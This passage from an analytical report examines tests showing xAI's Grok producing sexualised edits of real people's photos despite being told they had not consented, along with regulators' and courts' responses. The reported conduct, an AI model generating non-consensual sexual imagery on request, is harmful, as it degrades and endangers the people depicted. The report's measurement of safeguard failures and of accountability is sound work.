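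A reporter at The Verge got similar results with photos of himself in the app, on the website and in the chat function on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website did not require an account. Grok also put a woman in a bikini for a Reuters reporter, which does not support Engadget's suggestion that it might have stopped undressing women but not men.

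Reuters published the largest test on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, uploaded photos of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and told it that the people in the photos had not agreed.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82%, between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had warned that the picture was meant to degrade them. On 27 and 28 January Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67%.

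The late-January figure is the fairer measure of xAI's safeguards. The companies have given both 14 and 20 January as dates when filters were working on the app and website, and Reuters made its later attempts after both dates. Not every failed attempt was a refusal. Grok produced no sexualised image of the person in 24 attempts, but it replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of them. In the others, it gave an error message, did not answer, or showed somebody else.

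Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. It also found that the public @Grok account was posting far fewer sexualised images than before. So X's restriction reduced these images in public replies, where much of the abuse had taken place, but users could still get the same edits in private.

There is less evidence from later months. Offlimits made the video that helped persuade the Amsterdam judge on 9 March. In April NBC News found dozens of sexualised images of real people that users had shared on X over the previous month, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI under fire*. NBC's reporters counted only the images they came across, so their figure can't be compared directly with the thousands an hour of early January.

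In June WIRED found that Grok's own website was hosting dozens of sexualised fakes, some of them photorealistic, of celebrities and at least one member of the US Congress. IBTimes UK reported that xAI removed the material after WIRED asked about it. The review shows that Grok had made these pictures and that xAI had left them online. Because the pictures already existed, they are weaker evidence of what Grok would make for a new user that month.

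Nobody appears to have published an independent test since then. In October The News International repeated Reuters' findings without giving their date, which makes them look recent, but they almost certainly come from the January test. Publishing Ofcom's tests and the quarterly reports that the companies promised Canada could fill the gap.

### What a small test can show

One successful edit is enough to disprove a claim that Grok cannot make such pictures, but estimating how often it makes them takes far more attempts. Conger and colleagues counted 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days at the height of the abuse, or about 490,000 a day. At that rate, Grok posted as many images in about 17 seconds as Reuters made attempts in its whole test, which was 98.

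Grok complied with 67% of Reuters' 43 attempts in late January, but that is not a measure of how often all such requests succeeded. The attempts were not a random sample, because reporters chose the wording and often gave Grok more reason to refuse than an ordinary user would. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could have been anywhere between about 52% and 80%.

The fall from 82% to 67% is also hard to interpret. If Grok had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Reuters said it could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness.

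A small test is even less able to prove that a system is safe. If a tester sent 100 requests and Grok refused all of them, the real failure rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, Grok would produce 3,000 pictures a day if it received 100,000 such requests daily.

The comparison with other chatbots avoids some of these problems, because Reuters gave each chatbot much the same requests. Three large competitors were already refusing them in January, which shows that refusing was technically possible. This supports Virginia's accusation that xAI left out industry-standard safeguards, although a court would want a larger test, run while the misuse was at its peak.

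### What came before 14 January

India sent X its notice on 2 January, and French ministers reported Grok to prosecutors the same day. Counting from then:

- after 7 days, xAI limited @Grok's images to paying users;
- after 8 days, Indonesia blocked Grok;
- after 10 days, Ofcom opened its investigation;
- after 12 days, X announced its main restriction, and California announced an investigation;
- after 21 days, the 35 attorneys general sent their letter;
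- after 24 days, the European Commission opened proceedings;
- after 83 days, the Dutch judge issued the order;
- after 160 days, Canada's privacy commissioner published his finding.

X announced the restriction on 14 January, nine days before the attorneys general sent their letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. X is unlikely to have acted because it expected the letter, since the attorneys general met xAI only a few days before writing, probably after the announcement. They also treated the restriction as already in place. The EU proceedings, the Dutch order and the Canadian finding came too late to have prompted the restriction.

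Foreign governments that acted earlier may well have contributed to the changes in Grok. By 6 January, before users could see any restriction, authorities in the EU, France, India, Malaysia and Brazil had objected (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). xAI introduced the paywall the night before Ofcom's deadline for an explanation. X announced the main restriction four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation.

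The content of that announcement is better evidence than its timing. X limited its geoblock to places where the images are illegal. A company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to do that, so X was probably thinking about legal risk, which could have come from American states as well as from foreign governments.

Some press accounts give the foreign measures more credit than the dates support. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) describes the blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia and says Grok stopped non-paying users from making images "in response". This could refer to the paywall on @Grok, which came before either block, or to the wider paywall in March, which came weeks after both governments had lifted their blocks. Social Media Today attributes xAI's changes to the threat of "various regional bans". That explanation fits the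 dates for the main restriction but leaves out everything else that was happening.

### Other explanations for the January change

Press coverage alone might have been enough to change Grok. In May 2025 Grok began refusing similar requests after journalists wrote about them, and no regulator appears to have intervened. Coverage was far heavier in January. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* says that Musk "began bowing to pressure" that week, which covers public outrage as well as legal threats.

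App stores were another possible source of pressure. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok. Removal would have stopped new users from installing the apps on most phones, which could have hurt xAI more than any single country's block. Nearly 30 advocacy groups made the same request, but only after X had announced its restriction, so their campaign cannot have caused it. Apple and Google do not appear to have removed either app.

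The influence of California's investigation on the restriction is the hardest to judge. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported the investigation at 5:50 pm UTC on 14 January, the same day X announced the restriction. Engineers had probably been working on the restriction before that afternoon, but Bonta's investigation could have affected when X announced it or how broadly it applied. xAI may also have known about the investigation earlier, because officials often warn a company before announcing one.

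Bonta's cease-and-desist letter came two days later, too late to have caused the restriction, but it shows what xAI had reason to fear from California. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, Bonta accused xAI of "facilitating or aiding and abetting" the creation of such images. That accusation fits the maker of a tool much better than the laws many states wrote for individual offenders.

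xAI also had commercial reasons to act, since it was less than three weeks from becoming part of SpaceX. Foreign pressure probably played some part, but the dates cannot show how large a part, or whether xAI would have imposed the same limits without it. Internal messages from the second week of January could show it. Ofcom, the French judges and the states that are suing all have ways to demand such messages.

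### Changes after the letter

If Grok did refuse more often in late January, the attorneys general might deserve some credit, because they sent their letter on 23 January, between Reuters' two sets of attempts. But Reuters had asked xAI for comment at about the same time, the Commission opened its case on 26 January, and xAI may still have been adjusting its January filters. CBS found the edits still available three days after the letter.

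xAI widened the paywall around 19 and 20 March, about a week before the Dutch judge ruled, so the order cannot have caused the change. The lawsuit might have, because the judge had heard the case on 12 March. An xAI employee attributed the change to growing demand. No later product change has a clear public link to the Dutch order or the Canadian finding.

On 14 July xAI sued a user whom it accused of turning non-sexual photographs into child sexual abuse material (Maruf, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). The attorneys general had asked the company to act against such users, and the lawsuit matches one of their requests more closely than anything else xAI is known to have done since. But xAI sued almost six months after they asked, and the lawsuit also helped its defence that users are to blame, so it would have had reason to sue even if nobody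 had written to it.

Ofcom can take credit for X repairing its age checks. The News International also reports that Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok in October, but the repair is the only change the newspaper describes.

The company's claim in November that it acted promptly is hard to reconcile with its own dates, since X announced the main restriction 17 days after the companies began investigating. In the same statement, quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, the company describes Grok's protections as designed to refuse "explicit" images of real people. Reuters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex, so its results would not necessarily contradict that description. Protections limited to explicit images would not cover the bikini edits that started the scandal.

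### The letter beside the foreign measures

The table gives the position in early December 2026. Where a row has both a sum and a percentage, the higher amount applies.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Who is bound | What it can compel | Maximum penalty | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter from 35 US attorneys general | 23 January | Nobody | Nothing | None | No public reply; three signatories have sued |
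| Japan's request | 9 January | Nobody | Nothing | None | No public reply known |
| India's warning | 2 January | X | Removal of unlawful posts | Loss of immunity, if a court agrees | Removals and a promise |
| Brazil's orders | 11 February | X | Safeguards | Daily fines | No fine known |
| Blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | 10 to 16 January | Internet providers | An end to local access | None for xAI | Lifted after promises |
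| UK Online Safety Act case | 12 January | X | Evidence; changes after a finding | £18 million or 10% of qualifying revenue | Open |
| EU Digital Services Act case | 26 January | X | Evidence; interim measures; changes | 6% of turnover | Open |
| Canadian privacy finding | 11 June | X Corp. and xAI | Evidence; changes only through a court | None | Breach found; suspension refused |
| UK privacy case | 3 February | XIUC and xAI | Evidence; changes | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | Open |
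| Irish privacy case | 16 February | XIUC | Evidence; changes | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Open |
| Dutch injunction | 26 March | xAI, X Corp. and XIUC | An end to undressing people who live in the Netherlands | €10 million per company | In force; no known payment |
| Jess Asato's claim in London | 3 June | xAI, if she wins | Damages; possibly safeguards | No fixed limit | Defence filed |
| French criminal inquiry, deepfake offence | 2 January | People and companies under investigation | Evidence, including by search | Two years in prison and €60,000; €300,000 for a company | No known charges |
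| EU ban under the AI Act | 2 December | AI providers, including xAI | Evidence; changes | €35 million or 7% of turnover | No known case |

Five of the measures bind X but not xAI, so they do little to limit what users make in Grok's own app. In CBS's test, for example, the app digitally undressed a reporter for a user who appeared to be in Belgium, on the same day the Commission opened a case that did not cover the app.

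No measure with fines based on revenue has yet led to a decision about Grok. The Dutch injunction has a much lower limit on penalties, but it already binds all three companies. The difference is partly due to timing, because large fines take years and the AI Act ban had applied for only three days by 5 December. The fines may still eventually matter more than the injunction.

The letter looks most like Japan's request, since neither could compel anything. But Japan had no penalty ready if X ignored it, whereas each attorney general could sue. On 1 December, New Mexico, which the Illinois Attorney General lists among the signatories, became the third to sue. It accuses the companies of breaking state consumer protection laws (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). It is also suing Musk personally, and alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images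 of New Mexicans, including children (MadRobot, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*).

New Mexico wants a court order, the companies' profits from the violations and $5,000 for each wilful violation, twice what Virginia is asking for. Faisal (2026), in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, reports the state's claim that employees and testers repeatedly warned xAI and Musk, and that managers dismissed or ignored the warnings. If the state proves this, it will have stronger evidence that the violations were wilful than the January letter provides, because the warnings would have come from people who knew how Grok worked.
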